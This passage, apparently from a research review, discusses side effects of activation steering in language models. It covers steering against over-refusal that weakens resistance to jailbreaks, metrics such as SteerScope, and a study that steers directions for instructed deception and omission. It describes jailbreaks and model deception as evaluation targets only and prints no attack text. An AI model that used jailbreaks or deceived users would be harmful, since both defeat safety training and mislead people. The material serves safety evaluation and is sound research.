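An intervention can also cause harm on prompts unrelated to its purpose. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied steering against over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. A successful intervention makes the model answer these requests without changing anything else, a property they call specificity. They check whether the model

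- keeps its fluency and its unrelated skills (general specificity),
- still refuses requests that really are harmful (control specificity), and
- still refuses them when they come with a jailbreak, a text designed to get around the model's safety training (robust specificity).

The study tested five steering methods on four models, with 500 prompts for most measures. The robustness test combined 25 jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests. The table shows the average change across the five methods, in percentage points, for the versions designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests. Safety is one minus a classifier's harmfulness score.

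| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +7 | −4 | −25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +8 | 0 | −13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +27 | −5 | −10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +13 | +4 | −14 |

Without the last column, the benefits of steering would seem to outweigh its drawbacks. Safety with jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, although these comparisons aren't fully independent because the five methods for each model share one baseline. Goyal and Daumé describe the drop in Llama 3.1 8B as 35% to 55%, which is relative to a baseline of 0.55 and equals 19 to 30 points in absolute terms.

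An average over jailbreaks also understates the risk from a determined attacker, who can try all 25 and needs only one to work. The number of harmful requests that succeed with at least one jailbreak would measure that risk better, and it can be calculated from the existing answers.

### Side effects on 67 behaviours

Goyal and Daumé knew which side effect to look for, whereas *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measures how steering each of 67 behaviours, such as concision, empathy and refusal, affects all the others. The paper covers three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for 47 to 52 of the 67, depending on the model.

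For each of these, the researchers generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each of five strengths. A judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers fitted a line through the scores for each prompt, averaged the slopes, and converted the average into the total change over the range of strengths that left the text intact. This took about 128,000 answers per model.

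Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours had a significant side effect. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions in a small control experiment. In the two larger models, more than a fifth of the significant effects exceeded half a point. Two behaviours could also affect each other in opposite ways. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

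Each entry in the matrix is an average over prompts, so a rise of 0.2 points could come entirely from one prompt in fifteen going from the bottom of the scale to the top. The per-prompt slopes would show whether it did.

The paper then tries to forecast side effects from unsteered text. A behaviour's average sensitivity to steering better predicts which side effects will be large, while the paper's method better predicts whether steering will strengthen or weaken the behaviour. Among the tenth of effects that the method predicts will be largest, it gets the direction right for 68% to 78%, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

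For side effects that really are in the largest tenth, the forecast predicts the direction correctly 90% to 97% of the time. But it flags only 18% to 23% of these effects, so a developer who checked only the flagged behaviours would miss about four fifths of them, however accurate the forecast is about direction.

### Combining side effects into one score

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerScope, a set of 15 metrics for evaluating steering. One measures how clearly the target concept appears in the answer, on a scale from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects, including changes in fluency, mathematics, social bias, jailbreak success and false refusals. The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data.

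The evaluation covered 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. It combined the side effects by dividing each change by the range of its scale and taking an unweighted average. The strongest steering methods expressed the concept more clearly than a well-written prompt, but all of them had a larger combined side effect. On the 9-billion-parameter model, one method, A-PSR, raised concept expression by 1.3 points and worsened the eleven side-effect metrics by an average of 12% of their ranges.

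Averaging over metrics can hide a severe failure, just as averaging over prompts can. If jailbreak success rose by 55 percentage points and each of the other ten metrics improved by 5.5 points, the combined side effect would be zero.

Yang and colleagues checked whether their conclusion depends on weighting the metrics equally by drawing a million random sets of weights. When all sets were equally likely, at least 99.8% of draws had no method that beat the prompt on both concept expression and side effects. When they favoured weights concentrated on a few metrics, this share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. A developer who cares mostly about jailbreaks would weight the metrics this way, and should look at the jailbreak results directly.

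They also found that side effects tended to be worse when prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish than in English. On the smaller model, 11 of the 13 methods that worked well enough to compare reduced the answers' relevance to the prompt more in these languages than in English. Among these 11, the extra loss on the two-point scale was 0.001 for fine-tuning and 0.34 for DiffMean, a simple steering method.

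In the deception study, random directions serve as a baseline for side effects as well as benefits. At a strength of −1, the instructed-deception direction raised perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, from 4.8 to 7.3, while random directions raised it only to between 5.1 and 5.2. The judge still gave the steered answers a coherence score of 100. That score may be too high, because the validation answers that the judge scored below 90 averaged 50 from the judge and only 24 from the human rater.

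Too much steering could increase the behaviour it was meant to suppress. At a strength of −1.5, one direction for reducing omission raised the average omission score from 49.7 to 75.4, well above the range for random directions. Coherence fell to 56. A garbled answer leaves out the relevant facts, so the judge may have counted incoherence as deception.

### Choosing a summary for a deployment decision

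A developer deciding whether to deploy an intervention usually wants to know whether it will reduce the total harm from the model. The relevant measure is expected harm, which is the frequency of each kind of request times the probability of a harmful answer times the severity of that answer, summed over all kinds of request. A plain mean over test prompts gives expected harm only if the prompts match the mix of requests in real use and the scores are proportional to severity.

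With Goyal and Daumé's linear-probe method, Llama 3.1 8B's answer rate on harmless requests rose 10 points, but its safety score on jailbreaks fell 30 points. If that score is the share of jailbreak attempts that fail, then in 100,000 conversations with 1,000 such harmless requests and 10 jailbreak attempts, the steered model would answer about 100 more requests, but about 3 more attacks would succeed. Steering would reduce expected harm only if a successful attack is less than about 33 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. With 100 jailbreak attempts, the limit would be about 3 times.

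There is a strong case for making expected harm the main criterion, because it counts everyone affected. A rule against deploying any intervention that worsens the answers to some prompts would block an intervention that prevents a thousand harmful answers and causes one, even though the people it would protect matter as much as the person it would harm.

But there are good reasons to count the people or prompts made worse as well. The people who gain and the people who lose are often different, and one user's gain doesn't compensate another for a loss. Developers may also have a greater responsibility for harm that their own change introduces. And the count doesn't require deciding how many minor harms equal one severe harm, while the expected-harm calculation can depend entirely on that judgment. In the earlier yes/no example, the intervention fixed 28 harmful answers and caused 4 new ones.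 It reduced expected harm only if the new failures were, on average, less than seven times as serious as the ones it fixed.

The number of prompts that produce harmful answers may differ from the number of people harmed, because thousands of users may send one prompt while nobody sends another, and the same answer can be safe for one user and harmful for another. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) therefore has its evaluators separately rate how likely an answer is to harm a particular user and how severe that harm would be, each from 1 to 7. Advice to take on major debt, for example, is almost certain to harm someone with no income.

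Some newly harmful answers will only reflect sampling noise, so developers should rerun each prompt that produced one of the most severe new failures several times, both with and without the intervention.

One workable rule is to choose the intervention with the lowest expected harm among those that keep the rate of severe new failures below a limit fixed in advance. The direction share measures neither expected harm nor the rate of severe new failures. In the harm-scale example, 95% of prompts improved, but a limit of 1% on prompts that worsen by 20 points or more would have ruled out the intervention.
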